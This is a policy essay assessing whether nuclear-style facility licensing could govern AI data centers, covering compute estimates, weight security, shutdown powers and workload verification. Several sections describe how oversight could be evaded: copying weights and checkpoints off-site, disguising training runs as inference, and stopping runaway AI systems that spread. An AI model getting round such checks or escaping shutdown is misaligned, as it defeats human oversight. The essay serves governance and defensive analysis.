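The method's estimates are harder to check in China, where analysts have fewer documents to compare them against. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia with three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The northern zone has few cooling towers, so they excluded it as unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four apparently finished buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

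Satellite images suggest that three of the four buildings were operating. One image seems to show water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have colored "ghosts" around them, which appear when something moves while the satellite is taking the picture. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 MW in use because it leaves out the fourth building and assumes that about 76% of the rack space is occupied, the rate reported for the surrounding development zone.

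Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales about four months before each building opened. Their estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That interval includes the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, about 100,000 H100s, so anyone using these images to enforce it couldn't tell whether Horinger was above it.

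The estimate is good enough for a rough comparison. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, and the newer figure for Colossus 2 lowers this to between 5% and 6%. They consider Horinger one of the largest AI data centers in China and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it.

That search may have missed some. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart based on Epoch AI's data, lists only three Chinese sites among the 86 tracked and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Public claims about Chinese sites can also be hard to reconcile. In August 2026 the energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, with a planned capacity of 2 GW, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues toured the campus in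 September and, in *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (2026), give its planned IT capacity as up to 800 MW, with a first phase of 120 MW. Cooling and later expansion might explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

### What the images miss

Epoch AI warns that sites under about 100 MW are harder to find, but such sites can still hold large clusters. A 99 MW data center with as much computing power per megawatt as Colossus 2 would hold about 117,000 H100-equivalents, seven times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. At 40% of top speed, it would take about 25 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the 2023 order required developers to report a model.

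Sastry and colleagues add that someone could build a data center underground or inside another industrial facility, although they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way. Hiding one from its own government would be harder than hiding it from a satellite, because a licensing agency could ask utilities which customers are drawing 50 MW. The agency would have more trouble with a site that generates its own power or one in an uncooperative country.

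On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the figure at about 15%, when the database covered only 13 sites. Much of the remaining capacity is outside the database's scope rather than hidden. The database mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and US sites that will never reach about 100 MW.

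Power capacity also does not show who is using the chips, or for what. xAI built Colossus 1, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as its user, a change that required no alteration to the roof. Leases are often secret, so analysts may not know which developer occupies which building, let alone whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

### Counting in megawatts or in chips

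Sastry and colleagues are right that chips are easy to count, at least for someone who can enter the building. Choosing the unit for a license threshold is harder. New Carlisle has about a quarter more IT power than Abilene but a fifth less computing power, mainly because Amazon fills it with chips of its own design. Colossus 2 has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and Horinger about 480. A threshold in megawatts would therefore be more than twice as strict for Huawei as for SpaceXAI. A threshold in H100-equivalents would be equally strict for both, but an official couldn't check it from the electrical drawings.

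Even a correct count of operations can mislead, because the same amount of raw computing power can come to do more useful work. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew only 2.6 times.

### Who makes the chips, and who can get them

The owner of a data center can exclude a user by disconnecting the machines, and a regulator could order the owner to do it. Excluding a whole country is harder. The United States has been trying to do this since 2022 by controlling chip exports to China. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. The controls are one of the main reasons for this gap, but they last only as long as the US government chooses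 to keep them. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Export controls can work because so few companies make the chips. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues reported that Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data center graphics chips, the kind developers use for AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips. It printed the circuits with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build. Google's and Amazon's own chips have since given Nvidia more competition in design, but this does not by itself add manufacturers.

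*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI chip supply chain with nuclear trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, controls goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making AI chips have between one and three manufacturers. By this measure, AI chips are easier to control at the source than the equipment for a nuclear program.

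Many people can hold AI chips even if only a few companies make them. Manufacturers had delivered roughly 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, according to Epoch AI. In theory, that is enough for more than 900,000 clusters of 16, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Sales records would help an inspector check whether a licensed site had declared all its chips, but they would become less reliable each time someone resold the chips.

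Belfield also concedes that the nuclear comparison would be much weaker if better algorithms or training across several sites removed the need for huge clusters. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, reply that the most capable models will probably still come from the few developers with the most chips, as long as adding computation still improves models.

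### Compared with the reactor fleet

The United States has about 95 operating power reactors at some 55 plants. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers, most of them American, with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW. The five largest account for 28% of that. The IEA found a similar number, 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). Putting two resident inspectors at each of the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks would take about 200 inspectors, not many more than the 150 the NRC already employs.

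The number of sites will not stay that low unless the threshold rises. Only one data center in Epoch AI's records had reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, but more than 20 had by the end of May 2026. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The record for a single site has grown at the same pace, so the largest sites don't seem to be taking a growing share of the total. Licensing ordinary data centers would be a much bigger undertaking. Arnold (2026), an analyst at BloombergNEF, counted 831 data center sites of all kinds under construction in September 2025.

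Large AI data centers cost at least as much as reactors. Epoch AI estimates that they cost $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. By that estimate, Colossus 2 cost about $47 billion, and Fairwater Wisconsin would cost about $86 billion at its planned size. Vogtle's two new reactors cost more than $30 billion and can together generate about 2.2 gigawatts.

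The difference in construction time is much larger. Vogtle's two new reactors entered service more than 11 and 12 years after the NRC licensed them. In Epoch AI's November 2025 sample, which included projections, AI data centers took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of total power, including cooling. The low end was optimistic, since Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1 GW in February 2026, but in April the site still had only 38% of its latest estimated computing power. Even so, a regulator that took two years to review an application, as a nuclear regulator reasonably might, could take longer than the builder.

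A data center is also less fixed than a reactor. About two-thirds of the money is in equipment that the owner can unplug, truck away and install anywhere with enough power and cooling. A regulator that closed a 1 GW site would still have to track $26 billion worth of servers and network equipment.

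## Which of a nuclear regulator's powers would a facility license restore?

A law licensing AI data centers could give their regulator every power the NRC has over reactors. Some of those powers would work well and others would do almost nothing, depending mostly on whether what the regulator wants to control stays on the site.

In the table, "fully" means a regulator could get about the same result at a data center as the NRC gets at a reactor. "Partly" means the regulator could not achieve an important part of the power's purpose.

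| Power | At a reactor | At a data center | Restored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before construction and operation | The NRC checks the plans, then the finished plant | Check the plans, then test each building before it opens | Fully, for new sites |
| Choice of site | Keeps the reactor away from towns | Reject sites that are hard to guard | Partly, for security only |
| Physical security | Armed guards protect the plant and its fuel | Guards, isolated networks and limits on outgoing data protect the weights | Fully, while the weights stay there |
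| Inspection on site | Resident inspectors see the whole plant | Inspectors count chips and test locks, but can't see a computation | Partly |
| Records | Logs of operation, maintenance and fuel | Logs of chips, power, data transfers and customers | Partly |
| Incident reporting | The operator phones the NRC within hours | The operator reports thefts, break-ins and escaped AI systems | Partly |
| Ordered shutdown | Stops the chain reaction | Stops every computation on the site | Fully on the site, not elsewhere |
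| Revocation | Ends the right to operate; the NRC can take the nuclear material | Ends the right to operate; nobody can take back every copy of the weights | Partly |
| Emergency planning | Evacuation and shelter for the neighbors | Nobody nearby to evacuate | Not at all |
| Closure | Removes the radioactive material from the site | Removes the chips and wipes the drives | Not at all, once copies exist |

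### Permission to build and to switch on

Governments can already stop people from building data centers. In July, New York became the first state to freeze large data centers, and President Trump demanded a reversal the next day (Stan, *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’*, 2026). The freeze covers new data centers and lasts a year (Long and Webb, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, 2026). In October, Finnish authorities halted work at two Google data centers, less than a month after Google announced a €13 billion investment in the country (International Business Times, *Google's Massive Finland AI Bet is Facing Trouble*, 2026). A company can't easily hide or move a half-built campus, so an order to stop building is about as effective for data centers as for reactors.

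Permission to switch on is probably more useful, because by then an official can test the finished facility. For reactors with a combined license, the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* requires the NRC to announce the planned start at least 180 days before the company first loads fuel. Anyone affected then has 60 days to ask for a hearing, but must show that the plant fails, or will fail, one of the tests in its license. The NRC can let the plant run while a hearing is pending if it finds that this is safe enough.

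An AI regulator could write similar tests into a facility license. Inspectors might count the chips and compare the total with the application, check that the backup generators stop on command, and hire hackers to try to get a file of dummy weights out of the building. Six months' notice would be long for a campus that can reach 1 GW in just over a year, but it could run during construction.

Loading fuel clearly marks the start of a reactor's operation, and data centers have no close equivalent. They open one building at a time, and their owners later replace the chips with faster ones. The regulator would therefore need to approve each stage and each major upgrade. It would also have to license the hundred or so large sites that are already running. It could no longer refuse permission to build those sites, so its only real threat would be to close them.

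### Guarding the weights

Nuclear plants have armed guards, and the NRC tests them with mock attacks. At a data center, the main thing to guard is the model weights. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats frontier training sites as a distinct class of infrastructure because concentrating so much value in one place makes them targets for foreign states and their own staff.

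The usual yardstick comes from RAND (2024), a research organization that interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels (SL) for protecting weights. The top three would matter most for a license:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal hackers, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Guards or locks at all times; searches for intruders and hidden devices; software that makes the weights hard to copy |
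| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; a log of everyone who enters; no devices near the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone inside; eight independent layers of security |

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could now build SL5 inference data centers with proven technology, including data diodes, which carry data in only one direction. These sites would have fixed software and few outside connections, so RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response rather than general use. Training is harder to protect this way because engineers keep changing the code.

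*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard that covers training too, written by members of a nonprofit task force that wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It puts the weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network inside a single facility. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, and hardware caps the rate at which data can leave. Anyone who needs to move more than the cap allows must carry it out on an encrypted drive.

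The cap on outgoing data is the part that most resembles nuclear security, because someone stealing the weights would probably have to carry something out of the building, as a plutonium thief would. At one megabit per second, the file for Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days to send, compared with 11 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. A 10-terabyte file would take two and a half years. A one-megabit connection could still carry about 30,000 tokens of text per second, enough for perhaps a thousand people to chat with the model at once, but not millions. A cap this tight would therefore suit a site that trains models or uses them for research.

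A license issued before construction suits security on this scale. Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies can't add such security at short notice, since it affects the walls, power supply, choice of chips and vetting of staff. In their draft, the company's own security chief or site manager certifies the facility. Under a facility license, a government inspector could do this instead.

License conditions could draw on *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from NIST, the US government's standards agency. According to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft analyzes threats and gaps in protection and recommends basic measures. Another RAND report includes government-enforced standards among its models for making developers comply. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that market forces won't produce enough security,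 although companies do want to protect their property. Under the approval scheme Salvador proposes in *Certified Safe*, a regulator would verify security measures before authorizing a training run. A licensed site could already have most of those measures in place.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how much of this is necessary. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

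More basically, a license protects only the copies of a model's weights at the licensed site. According to *Security*, a talk about protecting data centers and weights, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though this should become less common. Developers also have to copy weights to other data centers to serve customers around the world. RAND points out that excellent security at one site doesn't help if a thief can find a less secure copy, so every site that holds the weights would need similar protection.

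Even then, people could leak the methods behind a model. According to another RAND report, these methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories, which makes them much harder to contain than weights.

### Cutting the power

Stopping a data center is physically simpler than stopping a reactor. A reactor's operators can end the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling long afterwards. When chips lose power, they stop computing and start to cool. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider shutdown fairly simple if the AI system is running only in data centers, but they doubt anyone could shut down a system that has spread to large numbers of personal computers.

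The obvious method, cutting the site off from the electricity grid, works badly. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to a runaway AI system quickly. A training run can also continue on a data center's own generators. In two recent events, data centers that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. This is normal enough that, in an October order to prevent blackouts, the US government allowed an electricity distributor to direct large customers to their backup supplies (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*).

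Colgan and colleagues think that if a company won't shut down its system voluntarily, the realistic way to force it is to go to court. They also criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system instead of how to stop it.

A facility license could settle both questions. It could name the official who may order a shutdown and require the operator to carry it out within, say, an hour. It could also require switches that disconnect the batteries and generators as well as the grid, and annual tests of those switches. The regulator would give orders to the company that runs the machines, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom, so it wouldn't need the local utility's help.

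The NRC's procedure would also prevent a company from delaying a shutdown by going to a hearing. According to the eCFR, a license holder has 20 days to answer an order, unless the order sets another deadline. If the order takes effect immediately, the holder can ask a hearing officer to lift the immediate effect on the grounds that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC staff normally have five days to respond to the request, and the officer can't suspend the order while considering it.

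Governments can also stop a model without closing the facility that runs it. Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*, writes that Washington switched off an AI model in three days in June, when Anthropic cut off access after receiving a national security order. This worked because the company still controlled the model and obeyed. Three days would be long enough to copy the weights many times, which is a reason to have a faster procedure ready.

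### Inspectors, paperwork and phone calls

According to the NRC's enforcement policy, inspections and investigations uncover most violations. Barnett and colleagues rate periodic inspections and continuous monitoring of data centers as technically ready, but they rate tracking chips through their own hardware as far from ready. An inspector could count servers, check the fences, test the emergency switches and interview the staff. It is less clear whether an inspector could also find out what the chips are computing.

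Tight security complicates inspection. Under the SL5 draft, only people with the highest clearance may enter the protected area without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. An AI inspector with the same free access as an NRC inspector would be one more person who could steal the weights, so the regulator would have to vet its staff as strictly as the developer vets its own.

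Reactor operators keep records of maintenance, radiation and nuclear material. A data center could log its chips, electricity use, outgoing data and customers more cheaply, since computers record much of this automatically. Computer records are also easier to alter, which is why RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) calls for protecting the logs in hardware. Even accurate logs might show only that a customer used 50,000 chips for a month, without showing what the customer used them for.

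Incident reporting would be easy to write into a license. Reactor operators must phone the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency, and have a few hours longer to report less urgent events. Data center operators could have the same deadlines for reporting break-ins, missing chips, unexplained data transfers, and AI systems that get around their restrictions. Microsoft suggested that operators, developers and the regulator continuously exchange information about threats, which could give other sites time to prepare.

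The operator may not know that an incident has occurred. Instruments at a reactor detect a radiation leak, but the theft of a file can go unnoticed because the thief copies it and leaves the original in place. The operator may also rent the cluster to a developer and never see what the developer's model does for its users. A facility license would have to require the developer to report incidents too, or the regulator would miss many of the important ones.

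### Powers that depend on the hazard staying put

A regulator might care about a data center's location even though distance from towns does nothing against misuse over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues want security to influence the choice of site, because a building with land around it is easier to guard than one on a busy street.

Emergency planning carries over even less. US nuclear plants have traditionally planned to evacuate or shelter people within about ten miles, with sirens and regular drills. For an AI emergency, Barnett and colleagues suggest measures such as finding the computers a runaway system is using, strengthening identity checks at cloud companies, and building fail-safes into power grids and stock markets. These are sensible, but other companies and agencies would have to carry out most of them. The data center's plan could cover little beyond disconnecting the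 site and telling people whom to call.

Revocation is a stronger power over reactors than it would be over AI clusters because the government can take the dangerous material away. When the NRC revokes a license, the Atomic Energy Act lets it take back the nuclear material immediately. In cases of extreme importance to security or public safety, the NRC may enter the plant and operate it before the usual legal proceedings, as long as the government pays compensation. An AI regulator could seize chips and drives, but it could never be sure it had every copy of the weights. Microsoft conceded in 2023 that moving weights across borders is "trivial". RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

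Closing a site for good has the same weakness. A nuclear plant's owner sets money aside for decommissioning, and the NRC ends the license only after the owner has cleaned up the site. A data center would be far easier to clean up. The owner could wipe the drives and sell the chips within months, leaving no hazard in the ground, but any copies of the weights stored elsewhere would remain.

Shutting down a data center would also affect users who have done nothing wrong. When the NRC shuts down a reactor, it stops the process that creates the hazard. Most of the work in a data center is ordinary computing, and the chips that train a dangerous model one day may answer homework questions the next. Colossus 2 has three users, so closing the site over one company's training run would also halt the other two users' work.

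Closing a power plant hurts its customers too, though grids keep some spare capacity for such cases. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC can order a plant to keep operating after revoking its owner's license if the public needs the electricity. An AI law could include a similar exception that kept inference going while training stopped, provided inspectors could tell the two apart. The law would also need milder penalties, because a regulator that could only shut down a whole campus would probably hesitate to punish any violation. The NRC can send a notice of violation, demand information or impose a fine, and it normally grades violations on a four-step scale of severity.

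### Suspending a 1 GW campus

Suppose a campus has 1 GW of IT power and 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The developer is using 800,000 of them to train a model with 5 trillion weights, and the other 400,000 serve customers. At 40% of top speed, the 90-day run would take about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 65 times as much as training Llama 3.1 405B took. On day 45, the regulator finds that the operator lied about its security and immediately suspends the license.

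The training run and the service to customers both stop within the hour. Customers lose their service unless the developer has spare chips elsewhere, but the run loses very little. If the developer saves a checkpoint every hour (a copy of the weights and whatever else the software needs to continue), an abrupt power cut would destroy at most an hour's work. Restarting from a checkpoint is routine, as it was during Meta's run.

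A full checkpoint can be about seven times the size of the weights, because it also includes a more precise copy of them and running averages of past corrections. Here the weights would take up 10 terabytes and the checkpoint 70. Over a 100-gigabit link, the developer could send the checkpoint to another site in about an hour and a half, and may well have done so before the order arrived. With a one-megabit cap on outgoing data, the transfer would take almost 18 years. If the license also forbade the developer to keep copies elsewhere, and the operator had complied, the regulator could prevent the run from resuming anywhere by sealing the drives. How much a suspension achieves therefore depends on the license's security conditions.

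If a checkpoint exists elsewhere, the developer still needs a site where it can resume training. The remaining work would have taken 45 days on 800,000 H100-equivalents. Even if the new chips were compatible and the move took no time, the work would take 90 days at a site with 400,000 and 360 days at one with 100,000. Waiting out a 60-day suspension would mean finishing 105 days after the order, so moving to 400,000 chips would save at most 15 days, while moving to 100,000 would add at least 255. The developer might also try to combine several smaller sites.

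The regulator could block these moves by telling every other licensed operator to refuse the run. It would need to license all the large sites and recognize the run under another customer's name. It would then be regulating the run as well as the building. A site abroad could ignore the instruction.

The developer would lose a good deal of money in any case. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the campus loses about $16 million of its value every day if the servers and networks last five years and the buildings 20. A 60-day suspension would therefore waste nearly $1 billion, though the developer would save at most a few million dollars a day on electricity. Refunds, lost customers and a rival's head start could easily cost more. The threat of such losses should make most operators take their license conditions seriously.

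If the developer had kept a copy elsewhere, it would still have a half-trained model that had already received about 32 times as much computation as Llama 3.1 405B. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model toward the end of training, so this one might need a short final run of such adjustments to perform well. Compressed to one byte per weight, it would fit on about ten servers, which could run at another site even after the campus's license was suspended.

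### Is delay worth having?

Supporters of facility licensing can accept all of this and still want the power to suspend. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses "breakout time" to mean the time someone would need to carry out a forbidden AI activity. In the example, a developer with the whole training cluster could complete the run in 90 days, while one limited to 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about two years. Officials would then have much longer to notice the run, test the checkpoints and decide what to do, although better algorithms could shorten that time.

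The amount of computing power matters after training as well. Ten servers can run a stolen model for a few users or a small group of hackers, but they can't run a million copies at once. If the danger comes from large numbers of AI agents working together, say on cyberattacks or AI research, closing the large sites would reduce it even after the weights had been stolen.

Nuclear regulation doesn't offer complete control either. The NRC can't recall radioactive material once it has spread, so its powers are useful mainly because it can act before that happens. Barnett and colleagues similarly expect that regulating a dangerous AI system after its release would require much more intrusive measures and might not work at all.

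This is a good argument for acting early, but it doesn't show that any particular delay is justified. Stopping one company for two months gives the public little extra safety if a less careful competitor finishes a similar model in the meantime. The delay helps more if the company uses it to fix the security failure, or if the same rules apply to its main rivals. A regulator would also sometimes be wrong, and each mistake on a campus this size could cost the company about a billion dollars and cut off customers who had no part in the dispute.

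## Can an inspector tell what a licensed cluster is doing?

A power reactor mainly makes heat to generate electricity, while the chips in an AI cluster can switch between training, experiments and serving customers. This wouldn't matter for a license that only capped the number of chips on a site. But several proposals for approving AI projects single out training, because that is when a model gains most of its abilities.

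Suppose a facility license let a company serve customers freely but required separate approval for any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. An inspector would have to find out which chips were working together, whether they were changing a model's weights, and how many operations the run had used so far. Checking what computation a set of chips has performed, called workload verification, is much harder than counting the chips.

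### Where the computing goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on computing in 2024, with $5 billion going to research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion to inference. The final training runs of the models it released cost just under $500 million, or about 7% of the total. The rest of the R&D money went to experiments, basic research, data generation and models that OpenAI never released. An inspector who looked at a random dollar's worth of OpenAI's computing would most likely have found one of these other R&D uses.

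The estimate relies partly on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes projections for the end of the year. It also leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish their accounts when they went public in January 2026. Final training runs also took a minority of their R&D spending (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

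| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Final runs as a share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Unknown |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 12.3% |

The spending figures for the last three companies come from Epoch AI, which calls the Anthropic ones somewhat speculative. The shares in the last column cover slightly different periods for the two Chinese companies. They are also shares of spending, and final runs' share of operations is probably higher because they keep the chips busier than experiments do.

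Newer figures don't show a steady shift in either direction. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). These are company-wide totals, so any one campus could have a very different mix.

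The size of the final run can also be a poor guide to the size of a project. GPT-5's final run used less computation than the final run of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $9 billion on R&D computing in 2025, up from $5 billion the year before. Under a license triggered by the final run, GPT-5 would have counted as the smaller project.

### Training that consists mostly of inference

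In pre-training, the first stage of training a language model, the model learns to predict text the developer already has. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text it then learns from. The developer gives it a problem, such as a programming task, and it makes many attempts. Software scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The updated model then tries more problems.

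Generating an attempt takes the same computation as answering a customer, about two operations per weight for each token. Training on the attempt takes about six. If the developer trained the model once on every attempt, generation would account for only a quarter of the operations but most of the time, because the model generates text one token at a time. The chips must fetch the weights from memory again for each token, so they are idle for much of the run.

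If the chips ran at 5% of their top speed while generating and 40% while learning, generation would take up 73% of the run's time. If the developer also discarded three out of four attempts, it would take up 91%. These speeds are illustrative, but Denain and Wu also describe reinforcement learning as inference-heavy and assume it uses chips much less efficiently than pre-training does.

A developer can split training between separate chips, using some to generate attempts and others to adjust the model's weights. The chips that generate attempts would receive a new copy of the model from time to time and send back text. An inspector who saw only those chips might reasonably conclude that the site was serving customers, unless they noticed that hardly any requests came from outside the company.

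This loophole is significant because reinforcement learning is no longer just a small final step in training. xAI used about as much computation for it as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4 in 2025, according to a report that Ord (2025) cites in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*.

Ord, a researcher at Oxford, also describes a process in which inference and training are almost impossible to separate. The developer uses extra computation to get better answers from a model, trains a new model to give equally good answers without the extra computation, and then repeats both steps. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. It played 25,000 games against itself before each update and 29 million in all. By the end, it could play at a professional level even without searching through possible moves. In October 2025 Ord had not yet seen a developer use the process successfully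 for language models, and thought it might stall quickly.

Sometimes nobody knows at the time whether a computation is part of training. A developer could save the answers its model gave customers in March and train a new model on them in June. The chips would have done the same thing in March if the developer had deleted the answers, so no meter could detect the difference. A law can still define which computation counts, and Ord interprets the European Union's AI Act as counting inference during training toward a model's total. But an inspector would need the developer's own records to know which answers were used for training.

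### More computation after training

A second problem is that a threshold for training computation could miss capable models even if inspection were perfect. A model can often give better answers if it reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and picks the best. Ord cites an estimate that using 10 times as much computation at inference improves performance about as much as using 3 to 10 times as much in pre-training, until the gains level off. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much inference. Its training computation would still be only a tenth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with "systemic risk".

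Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the training thresholds in the EU's act and in President Biden's revoked order both ignore inference. Drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, Ansari adds that a developer can build a capable model while staying under a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, or enlarging an existing model.

How much this weakens a facility license depends on how often someone needs the better answers that extra computation gives. A model with 90 billion weights, trained on 1.85 trillion tokens, would take about 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A 1,000-token answer from it normally takes 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so an answer using 10,000 times as much computation would take 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. One server with eight H100s, running at 10% of top speed, could produce that answer in about 38 minutes. At that speed, producing a million such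 answers a day would take more than 200,000 H100s.

Someone who wanted a few excellent answers, perhaps about how to make a biological weapon, could therefore manage without a large data center. A company that wanted to replace thousands of workers would need one, and a license triggered by the site's total computing capacity would cover that company even if it never trained a model. Ord warns, though, that developers can split inference across smaller sites more easily than training, which would make large data centers less necessary and monitoring them less informative.

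Ord doesn't think regulators should give up training thresholds. Heavily trained models benefit from extra inference too, so the most capable models will probably still be ones that took a great deal of computation to train. Extra inference eventually stops helping, although companies keep raising the point at which that happens. For example, OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

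Ord suggests a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models specially trained to reason at length. He also suggests testing what a model can do when it has plenty of computation to use. The EU's code of practice already requires developers to take inference into account. Ansari similarly argues that training thresholds are useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look but can't regulate what happens afterwards.

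This seems right for facility licensing too. A regulator could use training computation to decide which projects to examine first, as long as it didn't assume that everything else on the site was harmless.

### Records that cloud providers keep

Companies that rent out chips already keep records to bill their customers and fix faults, and these records are the easiest evidence to get of what a cluster is doing. For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues interviewed cloud providers and read their privacy policies to find out what data they collect.

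| Kind of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, bank details, internet address | Yes | Often |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Sometimes, by making the work slower |
| Server | How busy the chips and memory are | Some do | Sometimes, by making the work slower |
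| Workload | Code, training data, settings | No | – |

Billing records set an upper limit on the size of any training run. A customer who rented 10,000 H100s for 90 days could have performed at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in the usual training format, even at top speed. An inspector could therefore rule out a 10²⁶-operation run on those chips without knowing anything else about the work.

For the largest developers, the upper limit that billing records put on computation is too high to be useful. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40% of top speed, that many H100s could reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 40 hours. An inspector could tell from billing records that OpenAI was able to cross the threshold about four times a week, but not whether it did.

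A provider could try to classify a customer's work by measuring chip use and network traffic. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between servers and little traffic to or from the internet. The customer would also declare what the chips were for, and the provider would investigate if the measurements didn't match the declaration.

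In a laboratory study, researchers trained classifiers on measurements from more than 3,000 AI jobs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The classifiers identified which of ten types of model a job used with 95% accuracy. But recognizing the type of model is different from distinguishing training from inference. Heim and colleagues add that the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, so real work would be more varied. Even a 5% error rate could be too high, because a provider that checked 1,000 lawful jobs a month would wrongly flag about 50.

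A customer could disguise a training run as another workload, though this would slow it down. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that nobody has systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion, and that they become less accurate when a customer splits a run among providers. Heim and colleagues wrote before reinforcement learning became a large part of training. They treated it as a later stage that used a smaller set of data, and rated classification as "likely feasible" only for large-scale pre-training and inference. A reinforcement learning run that alternates between generating outputs and learning from them may not match either pattern.

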